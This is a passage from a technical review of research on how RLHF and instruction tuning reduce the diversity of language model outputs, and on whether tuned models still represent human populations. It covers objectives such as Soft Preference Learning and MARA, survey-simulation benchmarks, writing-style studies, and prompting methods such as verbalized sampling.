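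Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. An answer is correct if the last token equals the first, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. However, the model's choice of last token can depend only on the middle one. Its accuracy before training was about 35%. After training with $\beta = 0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. With $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone.

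The model's blind spot explains only part of this collapse. A model with this restriction can produce at most three sequences if it is never wrong, because the middle token must determine the first. But it could have divided its probability among 000, 010 and 020, which would have reduced its KL penalty with no loss of accuracy. The restriction therefore accounts for the fall from nine sequences to three, and the fall from three to one happened because training failed to find the best policy available. Dymetman reports a related failure in a version of the model without the restriction. That version could represent the filtered model, but training with a small $\beta$ still collapsed. Starting from a solution found with a larger $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem.

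GX-Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up writing only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which was more likely before training. Equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio, so unless the model almost never wrote 2 to begin with, training narrowed its output more than the objective required.

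One response is to train directly towards the filtered model. The forward KL can be used for this, but the reverse KL can't, because it is infinite for any policy that is ever wrong. Dymetman describes his work with Kruszewski and colleagues (2026) using a family of divergences that lie between the forward and reverse KL. Training closer to the forward KL gave more varied but somewhat less accurate answers. The same trade-off is severe in the three-token example, where the restricted model that best covers the filtered model is right only about 39% of the time.

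### Raters who prefer typical answers

So far the reward has been a neutral measure of quality. Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that raters also tend to prefer the more typical of two answers. To see what this would do, suppose the reward is the answer's quality $q(y)$ plus a small bonus $s\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for being likely under the reference. The best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+s/\beta}\;e^{q(y)/\beta}.$$

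Equally good answers no longer keep the ratio they had in the reference model. If the reference splits 75/25 between two such answers, then with $s = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 1.5 and the common answer rises to 84%. At $\beta = 0.01$ the exponent is 6, and it rises to 99.9%. Among equally good answers, this is equivalent to lowering the temperature for whole answers. Kadavath and colleagues corrected similarly stretched probabilities with a temperature of 2.5, though their result doesn't show that raters' taste was the cause.

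West and Potts' small poetry contests offer limited support for the idea that annotators prefer typical text, since a model trained on their annotators' judgements would gain little from being original. But annotators who don't value originality don't necessarily prefer typical text. Such a preference also can't explain any narrowing under RLVR, where a program checks the answers regardless of how familiar the phrasing is.

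### Changing the objective

Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights, $\alpha$ for the entropy and $\beta$ for the pull towards the reference. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\;e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Ordinary RLHF is the case $\alpha = \beta$. If $\alpha = 1$, the model in the 60/40 example again outputs A 60% of the time, even when $\beta = 0.1$. If $\alpha = 0.2$, it outputs A 88% of the time.

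Slocum and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct with Soft Preference Learning and with DPO, then asked each model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. Both sample stories from the DPO model were about a Dr. Amelia and her father. Raising that model's sampling temperature to 1.4 brought in other characters but also strings of non-words. Soft Preference Learning with $\alpha$ at twice $\beta$ produced different doctors and relatives, with much less damage to the text. They also report that Soft Preference Learning gave better results on hard maths problems when the model gets several attempts, and better calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

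Quality suffers when $\alpha$ is large, and they found that a value between $\beta$ and 1 worked best. One reason they suggest is that some disagreement between annotators is error. Annotators disagreed 37% of the time in their preference data, and exaggerating the majority view averages out some of the errors. Another possible reason comes from the formula. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the model raises the reference's probabilities to the power 0.1. A garbled sentence that is a million times less likely than a fluent one under the reference becomes only four times less likely, and the reward model has to rule it out.

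GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and adjust the rewards. Their method, MARA, picks out the answers whose reward is above a threshold and finds the one among them, $z$, that the reference considers most likely. Every answer $y$ above the threshold then receives the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

A good answer gets a larger bonus the rarer it is under the reference, and the bonus exactly offsets that rarity. In the earlier maths example, the unusual method would earn 1.27 instead of 1, and the best policy would use the two methods equally often. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often.

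The gains were smaller for open-ended chat. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. They checked quality with a second reward model that was not used in training.

| | Second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Embedding variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
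| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA scored best on quality and on the number of distinct answers, but the counts have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward version has a noticeable lead in distinct answers. MARA recovered none of the embedding variety that training had removed. In a separate drug-design test, it found more unique high-scoring molecules on average, but they were no more varied in structure.

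Giving every good answer the same probability also doesn't restore the human distribution, in which some good answers are much more common than others. Above the threshold, the reference model no longer keeps unlikely answers unlikely. If an answer exploits a mistake in the reward model and is a million times less likely than $z$ under the reference model, MARA gives it the largest bonus and, at the optimum, makes it as likely as $z$.

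## Do tuned models still answer and write like a population of people?

How base and tuned models compare with real people depends on whether the model has to speak as one person or describe how a group would answer.

### Speaking as one person in a conversation

Kang and colleagues used five collections of English dialogue. One consists of Reddit threads, and two (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat) contain people's conversations with chatbots. In MultiWOZ people look for restaurants and other services in Cambridge, and in DialOp one person plans a trip for another. The researchers removed one human turn from each conversation and had each model write the missing turn eight times. The base models continued the transcript, while the tuned models were told to continue as the user, so the two versions of a model differed in their prompts as well as their training.

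Perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, measures predictability. A perplexity of 13 means the model was as uncertain as if choosing evenly among 13 tokens. The table gives the perplexity of the human replies and the model's own replies on Reddit, along with MAUVE, a score for how closely the two sets of replies match. In each cell, the first figure is for the base model and the second for the tuned one.

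| Model | Human replies | Model's own replies | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 19.3 → 6.9 | 0.97 → 0.69 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 17.2 → 10.4 | 0.97 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 → 36.8 | 17.9 → 2.9 | 0.96 → 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 16.5 → 2.8 | 0.97 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 → 129.9 | 23.3 → 3.8 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 21.2 → 3.3 | 0.96 → 0.78 |

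The effect of tuning was in the same direction in all six pairs, but its size varied widely. The tuned Qwen3 14B's perplexity was 26 times as high on human replies as on its own, while the tuned Mistral model's perplexity was fairly similar on both.

The base models' own replies were less predictable than the human ones, with perplexity 1.4 to 2.5 times as high on the two chatbot collections. This may be because base models are somewhat too varied, or because the newer ones had already seen some of the human replies, since some of these conversations were public before those models were trained. On WildChat, the tuned Llama and Mistral models also had higher perplexity on their own replies than on human ones, so not all tuned models show extreme self-predictability.

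MAUVE compares whole sets of replies. A clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings of the replies into bins. This gives one histogram $P$ for the human replies and another, $Q$, for the model's. The method then blends the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, and plots the points

$$\Big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\Big)$$

as $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, where $c$ is a positive scaling constant. The first coordinate falls when the model writes things that people rarely write, and the second falls when people write things that the model leaves out. MAUVE is the area under the curve. If the histograms are identical, the score is 1. Blending keeps the divergences finite even when one histogram has an empty bin.

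The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and the two chatbot collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, except that Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.86 on WildChat and 0.82 on LMSYS-Chat. The tuned models scored between 0.41 and 0.90 on these three collections. On MultiWOZ and DialOp, where the speaker has specific goals to pursue, the base models scored only 0.46 to 0.71. They no longer seem to imitate human speakers well there, although most still scored higher than their tuned versions.

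MAUVE embeds only the replies, not the conversations they belong to. If you shuffled the human replies so that each one answered the wrong person, the score would still be 1. A high score therefore shows that a model produces the right overall mix of replies, but only the perplexity results show whether it also predicts which reply fits which conversation.

### Where the tuned models gave themselves away

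In DialOp, a person or a model plays a traveller with a private list of preferences, such as a budget or a liking for Ethiopian food. Tuned models mentioned 2.8 to 6.6 of these preferences per turn, compared with about 0.9 for humans and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. In one conversation, the assistant first asked how the traveller was doing. The human and the base model both said they were fine, while the tuned model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted recommendations for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating.

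The ratio probably exaggerates the difference. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash did the counting, and Kang and colleagues say that tuned models tended to repeat the list's wording while base models paraphrased it. Repeated wording is easier to spot, so Gemini may have missed more of the base models' preferences. Even so, it would be odd for a person to answer "how are you?" by listing their requirements, but it makes sense for a model trained to follow the instructions in its prompt.

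The Qwen2.5 models are the main exception. For MultiWOZ, Kang and colleagues used a classifier to label the function of each turn, such as requesting information or thanking someone. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of human and model label sequences (0 if identical, 1 if they don't overlap). For three-turn sequences, tuning increased the distance in the other model families, for example from 0.331 to 0.389 for Qwen3 14B. For Qwen2.5 it fell slightly, from 0.325 to 0.310 at 7 billion parameters and to 0.321 at 14 billion. The tuned Qwen2.5 models also had slightly higher MAUVE scores than their base versions on MultiWOZ.

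These same tuned models gave about 2.5 effectively different replies out of eight in each MultiWOZ conversation, compared with about five for the base models. So a model can roughly match people across a whole collection of conversations and still vary little in its replies to any one of them. Kang and colleagues had only one human reply per conversation, so they couldn't measure how much people's replies to the same conversation would have varied. They also removed exact duplicates before measuring variety, which probably made the tuned models look more varied than they were.

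Kang and colleagues use this distinction to criticise a well-known 2025 result in which judges took a GPT model for the human about 70% of the time in a Turing test. The figure would be 50% if judges couldn't tell the two apart, so at 70% they could tell them apart fairly well but were mislabelling them. The best way for a model to fool such judges is to always give the reply that seems most human, whereas real people's replies vary and are sometimes strange. The test therefore doesn't require a model to match the human distribution of replies, and may even reward a collapsed one.

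Their proposed method has a base model write several candidate replies and a tuned model pick one without changing it. With Mistral's base model writing and the tuned Qwen3 14B choosing, the three-turn distance on MultiWOZ fell to 0.280, lower than for any model alone. When the tuned Qwen3 both wrote and chose, the MAUVE score on MultiWOZ was only 0.10. A tuned model seems better at recognising a suitable human-like reply than at producing one.

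### Predicting how a population answers

Survey questions test something different, because a model can describe how a population's answers divide even if its own answers don't vary. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions on political opinions, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality, answered by participants from more than 130 countries. It tested 45 models on predicting how each group's answers would divide.

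They measured error by the total variation distance, $\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$, and compared it with the error of the uniform guess $U$, which gives every option the same share:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right).$$

Suppose 70% of people say yes and 30% say no. A model that predicts 80/20 has an error of 0.1, compared with 0.2 for a uniform (50/50) guess, so it scores 50. A model that predicts 90/10 scores 0, because its error is also 0.2. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the uniform guess's average error over the whole dataset, because its error on a single question is zero when people are evenly split.

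The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Above about 10 billion parameters, tuned models generally scored higher than their base versions. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, scored 13.3 before tuning and 27.6 after. Small models often scored lower after tuning, including Olmo 2 7B, whose tuned version scored −21.4.

For 13 pairs of base and tuned models, Hu and colleagues plotted how much tuning improved predictions of human answers against the normalised entropy of those answers, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people divide evenly among the options. Tuning added up to 40 points where people agreed. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (a correlation of −0.94) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes/no question. Where people were more evenly divided, the base models predicted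 their answers better.

A mediation analysis, which is meant to separate the ways one thing affects another, estimated that tuning directly produced an average gain of 6.5 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better. The lower entropy of their predictions led to an estimated average loss of 1.7 points, so narrowing offset only part of the gain.

The base models' advantage on divisive questions is weaker evidence of human-like disagreement than it looks, because some of it may come from spreading probability evenly when they can't predict the answer. The score divides by a dataset average, so a model that does this scores very well on questions where people happen to be evenly split. The best base models scored only 12 to 16 overall, not far above the uniform guess.

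Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters, but had the tuned models write out percentages, because this worked much better for those models. A tuned model that correctly wrote "70% yes, 30% no" would get a perfect score even if it answered yes every time it took the survey itself. The benchmark therefore measures what tuned models can report about people, not how they answer when sampled repeatedly as respondents. Scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, which fits this reading, although the correlation covers only eight models.

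Another approach is to tune a model on human choices. Researchers made Centaur by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model on a large set of psychology experiments. Centaur scored 8.5, above the base model but below the ordinary tuned version at 16.6. It improved mainly by keeping the base model's ability to predict disagreement, while ordinary tuning improved predictions where people agree.

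### Recalling population statistics

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, found no sign that tuning damages knowledge of populations. They asked models questions based on ten American datasets, including the census, health surveys and arrest statistics, such as whether a 16-year-old had ever used marijuana. They read the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" and averaged them over both orders of the options, since models often favour one position. They also asked models to state the probability directly, in bands of five percentage points.

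On 94 tasks that combined two to five characteristics, such as age, sex and income, the tuned model did as well as or better than its base version overall in every model family with both versions available. Tuning raised the score from zero to a positive value on some tasks, but it lowered scores on some others for the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 models.

But every model did badly. The best average score among the open models on these tasks was 17 out of 100 with the yes/no questions and 33 when the models gave probabilities directly. On a subset of 63 tasks, simply giving every group the population average would have scored 46, more than any model Plečko and colleagues tested, including GPT-4.1. The equal scores of base and tuned models therefore mainly show that neither kind knows the statistics well.

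These results are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues. Whether a typical 16-year-old has used marijuana is a factual question, which a model can answer without speaking as a 16-year-old. Tuning can leave a model's knowledge of people intact, or make that knowledge easier to access, while making the model worse at imitating any one person.

### Grammar, vocabulary and style

Tuned models also have recognisable writing habits. Reinhart and colleagues (2025, *PNAS*), as summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), gave six models from the GPT-4o and Llama families 500 words of human text to continue for another 500, and counted 66 features of grammar and rhetoric. Tuned models used present participial clauses ("she left, closing the door") two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations ("the closure of the door") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and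 its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people. A classifier choosing between the six models and a human correctly identified the writer of a passage 66% of the time, against 14% by chance.

People's writing varies too, so a difference between model text and one human text means little by itself. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore divides the gap between model and human passages by the typical difference between two consecutive human passages. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of tuning by having a base model and its tuned version continue the same opening at the same length. It measures how much of the wording appears verbatim in a large body of human text, and reports that tuning moves the text away from human writing. Verbatim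 overlap is a rough measure, since a model that copied its training data would score as very human.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays by people and by language models. The models' essays had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives, which makes them less personal. Even when the models were supposed to make only minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. People revising their essays typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%.

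Asking a model to write in a particular person's style doesn't solve the problem. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews imitating individual reviewers. On a two-dimensional map of the reviews, each model's reviews formed their own cluster, though some models covered a wider range of styles than others. Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but if a model had imitated many people successfully, its reviews should have been scattered among theirs.

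Results on vocabulary are mixed. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people use more words and more varied phrases than language models do. But in one group of creative texts, *Human vs. LLM Creativity* found a higher lexical diversity score for models (191) than for people (97). The two papers may be measuring different things, because lexical diversity within one text can be high even if a model uses the same impressive words in every text, as GPT-4o's frequent use of "palpable" suggests.

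The evidence on grammatical imitation is also mixed. People in conversation tend to reuse each other's sentence structures, and Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, measured whether models do the same. Eight base models from the Llama and Gemma families, and their tuned versions, replaced one speaker from the sixth turn onward in 707 short English dialogues. A parser broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", and Eberstadt checked how many of the rules in the human's last turn reappeared in the reply.

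Tuned models reused 19% to 26% of the rules, and base models reused 14% to 17%. All the tuned models reused more than the people they replaced, while half of the base models were statistically indistinguishable from people. But tuned replies also contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to overlap with any text, and they overlapped more even with unrelated turns from other conversations. The higher reuse may therefore not be another case of tuning making models less human.

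When Eberstadt compared replies with the same amount of structure, the order reversed, and tuned models had about 40% lower odds of reusing a rule than base models. Base models had 2.0 to 2.5 times the human odds, and five tuned models had 1.2 to 1.7 times. The other three tuned models, all Gemma, showed no detectable difference from people.

Both comparisons are informative, because saying too much is one way a model can differ from how people talk. The dialogues are a weak standard of human conversation, though. They came from websites for English learners, and the models could write at most 40 tokens while the people had no such limit.

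### How human is the base model?

All these comparisons treat the base model as the version closest to people, and much of the evidence supports this. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, and Kang and colleagues cite it as evidence that base models are more faithful for social science. But a base model can be closer to people than a tuned model without its outputs being a sample of human behaviour.

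Pretraining text records what people write, which is only indirect evidence of what they do. In the airline example, someone who sends a polite email asking for a refund has little reason to post about it, and someone who forges a doctor's letter has good reason not to. A base model's probability for each method would reflect how often people write about it, whatever the tone. This matters for a quantilizer because its guarantee depends on how likely people are to take each action.

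Kang and colleagues point out that asking a simulated person what they will do elicits an intention, which people often fail to carry out. They recommend setting the scenario after the moment of action and asking what the person has just done. Hu and colleagues found that the best models predicted opinions and self-descriptions better than choices in gambles or moral dilemmas. Those choices were answers to questions, so real behaviour might be even harder to predict.

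Kang and colleagues also leave open which groups, besides people who write on the web, a base model over- or under-represents. Hu and colleagues asked the five best models, all tuned, to answer as people from particular groups. Accuracy dropped most when the groups were defined by level of religious practice (by 9.9 points, compared with 1.2 for gender). They had picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

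Training on more individual stories might not help much. Plečko and colleagues fine-tuned two models on short biographies built from the facts of real respondents to two health surveys, with 2,500 biographies per survey, and scores did not improve consistently. But a few thousand stories may be too few to teach a model how rates vary with age, sex, race and education.

A base model also has too much knowledge, because its training text includes encyclopedias and textbooks on every subject. To simulate a struggling student, it has to leave out most of what it could say. Kang and colleagues report that base models reproduce typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them, which limits their use for testing teaching software. The researchers are exploring a supervisor model that would estimate the probability that the simulated person knows a fact, and use it as the probability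 of accepting an answer that relies on that fact.

Kang and colleagues report that personality traits, too, correlate more strongly in simulated people than in real ones, so a population drawn from a base model may contain fewer people with unusual combinations of traits. A model can learn from ordinary text how anxious or sociable people use words. To reproduce how two traits go together, it needs examples that connect a person's writing with how that person describes themselves on both traits, and these are much rarer.

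Finally, the case for treating a base model as an approximation of human writing depends on people having written nearly all of its training text, which becomes less true as language models write more of the web. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that the variation in linguistic complexity across online writing fell sharply when ChatGPT appeared and continued to fall as people used such models more. This is a correlation over time, but in separate experiments, human texts also became more alike after language models polished them. A base model trained on web text from after 2022 may therefore learn some of the uniformity that tuning produced in earlier models.

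Some developers also deliberately add model-written text and example questions with helpful answers to the last part of pretraining. The pretraining loss is computed the same way whoever wrote the text, so if a chatbot wrote 10% of the continuations of some context in the corpus, a perfectly trained base model will write like that chatbot 10% of the time in that context.

The relevant share of model-written text is the share in each context, which can be much higher than in the whole corpus. Few people have ever written long, polite answers under the label "Assistant", so most examples of that format may come from models. A base model may therefore sound human when continuing a Reddit thread but like a tuned model when continuing a chat with an assistant. Kang and colleagues' experiments wouldn't reveal this, because their base models always wrote the human's side of the conversation.

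## Is the original distribution erased or still present in the tuned model?

Tuning could narrow a model's answers by erasing what the base model learned about the range of things people say, or by changing only which of those things the model produces. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation. Tuned models can still describe many distributions about as well as base models, but their ordinary samples don't follow the distributions they describe. Some prompts and some kinds of further training restore part of the lost variety.

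### Sampling from a distribution and describing it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested GPT-4o on tasks where the correct distribution is known. They asked it 200 times for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it never did, but it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

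They then stated a distribution in the prompt and asked for one draw from it per call. For a target of 70% A and 30% B, GPT-4o answered A all 200 times. With the percentages swapped, it answered B all 200 times, so the stated percentages affected which answer it gave but did not make its answers vary. When the prompt asked for 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, the model always gave 1.

Jang and colleagues measured the error as total variation distance, as in SIMBENCH. A plain request gave an average error of 0.52 over five targets. Seven other prompts, which included warnings about the bias and twenty example draws, gave errors of 0.43 to 0.52. When they asked the model to describe the distribution in a single call, either as a list of 20 outcomes or as probabilities, the error fell to 0.03.

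One of the failed prompts told GPT-4o to draw a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 meant A. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly every time, but its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A. The procedure needs a source of randomness, and the model's own numbers varied too little to supply it.

The lists of 20 weren't random either. Ten separate lists for the same target put the outcomes in nearly the same order, and the coin-flip lists tended to alternate between heads and tails. When the researchers asked for a list of one, the error rose back to between 0.30 and 0.60. A user who needs random draws would therefore do better to ask the model for probabilities and have an ordinary program draw from them.

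These tests are good evidence that sampling fails. They are only weak evidence that the model's knowledge survives tuning, because the prompt already contained the distribution and describing it meant little more than repeating it. In the version with probabilities, most of the remaining 0.03 is probably noise from the 200 draws a program made from them.

The test on real opinions is more informative, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions with five-point answers from Pew Research Center surveys. Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents usually write many short personas, ask the model to answer once as each, and pool the answers. With 100 personas, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party, GPT-4o's pooled answers had an average error of 0.46. When GPT-4o was instead asked once, without personas,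 to describe how the public had answered, its error was 0.22. Basing the personas on each question's actual respondents didn't help (0.48).

GPT-4o gave the same answer 50 times out of 50 for 57% of the persona and question pairs checked. One real person might do that too, but thousands of Americans share any given persona's six attributes, and they disagree with one another. A persona that always gives the same answer can't represent them.

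Pooling the personas was less accurate than describing even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst (0.49 against 0.34), so the advantage of describing was not limited to questions whose answers the model knows well.

It is harder to say how much knowledge an error of 0.22 represents. Pew publishes its results, so the model may remember some of them, and the paper doesn't give the error of a uniform guess. Plečko and colleagues provide more direct evidence that tuning doesn't change this knowledge. They found that tuned models recalled population statistics with about the same accuracy as their base versions.

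The sampling failure also appeared when Jang and colleagues repeated the tests with five other tuned models from five developers. Plain sampling missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases, while lists of 20 never missed by more than 0.05. The severity varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 as its random integer in all 200 calls, whereas GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in only 11% of calls and used 59 of the 100 numbers. On average, 200 uniform random draws would include about 87 different numbers.

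### Why raising the temperature doesn't help

Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected the calibration of their RLHF models with a single temperature of 2.5. The same approach fails here because the gaps between answers are too large and too uneven.

For the target of 70% A and 30% B, the log-probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the two answers differed by 14.75 nats, which means odds of about 2.5 million to 1. The target's odds are 0.7 to 0.3, a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ nats. Temperature divides the gap, so matching the target would take

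$$T = \frac{14.75}{0.85} \approx 17.$$

OpenAI's interface allows a temperature of at most 2, which would leave a gap of 7.4 nats between A and B, or odds of about 1,600 to 1. A temperature of 17 would also make thousands of irrelevant tokens nearly as likely as A and B, so most of the output would be junk.

Other targets would need different temperatures. For a 50/30/20 split, the gap between the top two answers was 3.75 nats, which needs a temperature of about 7, and one of the five-way targets needs a temperature above 55. If tuning had stretched every gap by the same factor, one temperature would undo it, but here the gaps bear little relation to the target. The instruction to answer 70/30 even widened the gap, from 6.5 nats without it to 14.75 with it, as if it were evidence that A is the correct answer.

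### Turning the tuning update up and down

To see whether tuning causes the failure, Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions on the five targets. Tuning raised the average error from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so the effect doesn't require RLHF. The base models weren't reliable samplers either, and all three missed both of the lopsided five-way targets by more than 0.20.

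The developers of Olmo 2 published the model after every stage, and its error grew at each one:

| Olmo 2 7B | Average sampling error |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 |
| After SFT | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 |

SFT and DPO added about equal amounts, and RLVR added less. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern in the variety of Olmo 3 Instruct's answers. Each stage started from the model produced by the previous one, so the figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would do to a base model.

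More training of any kind might also have this effect. Jang and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of the Qwen2.5 base model pretrained further on a very large amount of text. Its error was 0.168, lower than the base model's 0.203.

Their most direct test changes the weights gradually. Subtracting the base model's weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ from the tuned model's gives the update that tuning made, and the researchers added back a fraction $\alpha$ of it:

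$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, $\alpha = 1$ gives the released tuned model, and $\alpha = 1.25$ goes a quarter further from the base model than the developers did. The table gives the average sampling error.

| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
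| Olmo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to instruct | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

This comparison used the same prompt throughout. The earlier one was weaker because the base models saw three worked examples while the tuned models answered in their chat format. Qwen2.5's tuned version had an error of 0.540 in the chat format and 0.459 with the base model's prompt, so roughly a quarter of the gap between its base and tuned versions came from the prompt and the rest from the weights.

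The model at $\alpha = 0$ is the base model, so its behaviour returns there by definition. The more useful result is that the error changes smoothly between the base and released models and keeps growing past the released model. In Olmo 2, half of the update caused much less than half of the increase in error. But the researchers didn't measure how helpful the intermediate models were, so we can't tell whether one of them would be a good compromise.

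### Prompts that recover some variety

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses a tuned model's ability to describe a distribution to get varied output. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. The researchers reason that a tuned model gives the most likely response to any request, so a request for one joke returns one particular joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes returns a varied set. This fits the finding that GPT-4o's lists had the right proportions and hardly changed from call to call.

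Zhang and colleagues tested the method on about ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. For each task, they collected 30 responses to each of 100 prompts. They calculated diversity as 100 × (1 − average embedding similarity).

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five responses | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five responses with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

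Asking for a list with probabilities gave the highest scores, but a plain list accounted for most of the gain, from 59% for stories to 89% for jokes. Human raters also found that a plain list did nearly as well for jokes. For stories, they saw almost no benefit from a plain list but a clear benefit from adding probabilities. Across the creative tasks, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking for a list with probabilities recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

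*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no advantage in asking for probabilities along with a list of answers. On questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o's coverage after 50 answers was 89.8% with a plain request for all the answers and 84.3% when the request also asked for probabilities. With Llama 8B the two were almost equal. This study measured coverage of a known set of answers, while the other study measured how varied the models' stories were.

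The probabilities that the model writes also differ from the ones it samples with. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, five coffee jokes have probabilities between 0.07 and 0.18, which is far too high for the exact wording of a single joke if the model's jokes are varied. The written probabilities seem to work as an instruction to vary the responses more. When the prompt asked for responses with a probability below some threshold, lowering the threshold increased diversity further.

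Verbalized sampling can make simulated people behave more like real ones. Zhang and colleagues had models play the person being asked to donate to charity in 200 conversations. With verbalized sampling, the models' donations matched human ones better, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model they had fine-tuned on 739 real conversations. The simulated replies were still harder to read than people's.

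A simulation that needs one answer from each persona can't use a list or a description. For this case, Jang and colleagues vary the prompt from call to call by shuffling the answer options, rephrasing the question and moving the persona description. This cut the error on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36 at the same cost. Random changes to spaces and punctuation had almost no effect, and raising the temperature to 1.5 achieved about 15% of that reduction.

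Spreading out a collapsed set of answers nearly always brings it closer to a real population, so added noise alone could explain the improvement. The researchers offer some evidence against this. On two open models, the pooled answers moved closer to the distribution the same model described than to a uniform one. With GPT-4o, the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans had the right sign on 76% of 25 questions, up from 64%, a difference of only three questions. But the method raised Qwen2.5 7B's error on two-option questions from 0.15 to 0.22.

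### Training a model to match distributions

If twenty examples in the prompt don't get GPT-4o to sample properly, tuned models may have trouble adjusting to new evidence about what to produce. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found this difficulty more generally. The researchers gave models examples from a source, such as one person's survey answers, and had them predict the next one. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill, the tuned models learned from examples as well as they had before tuning. The researchers suspect that tuning gives models strong expectations that a few examples can't override.

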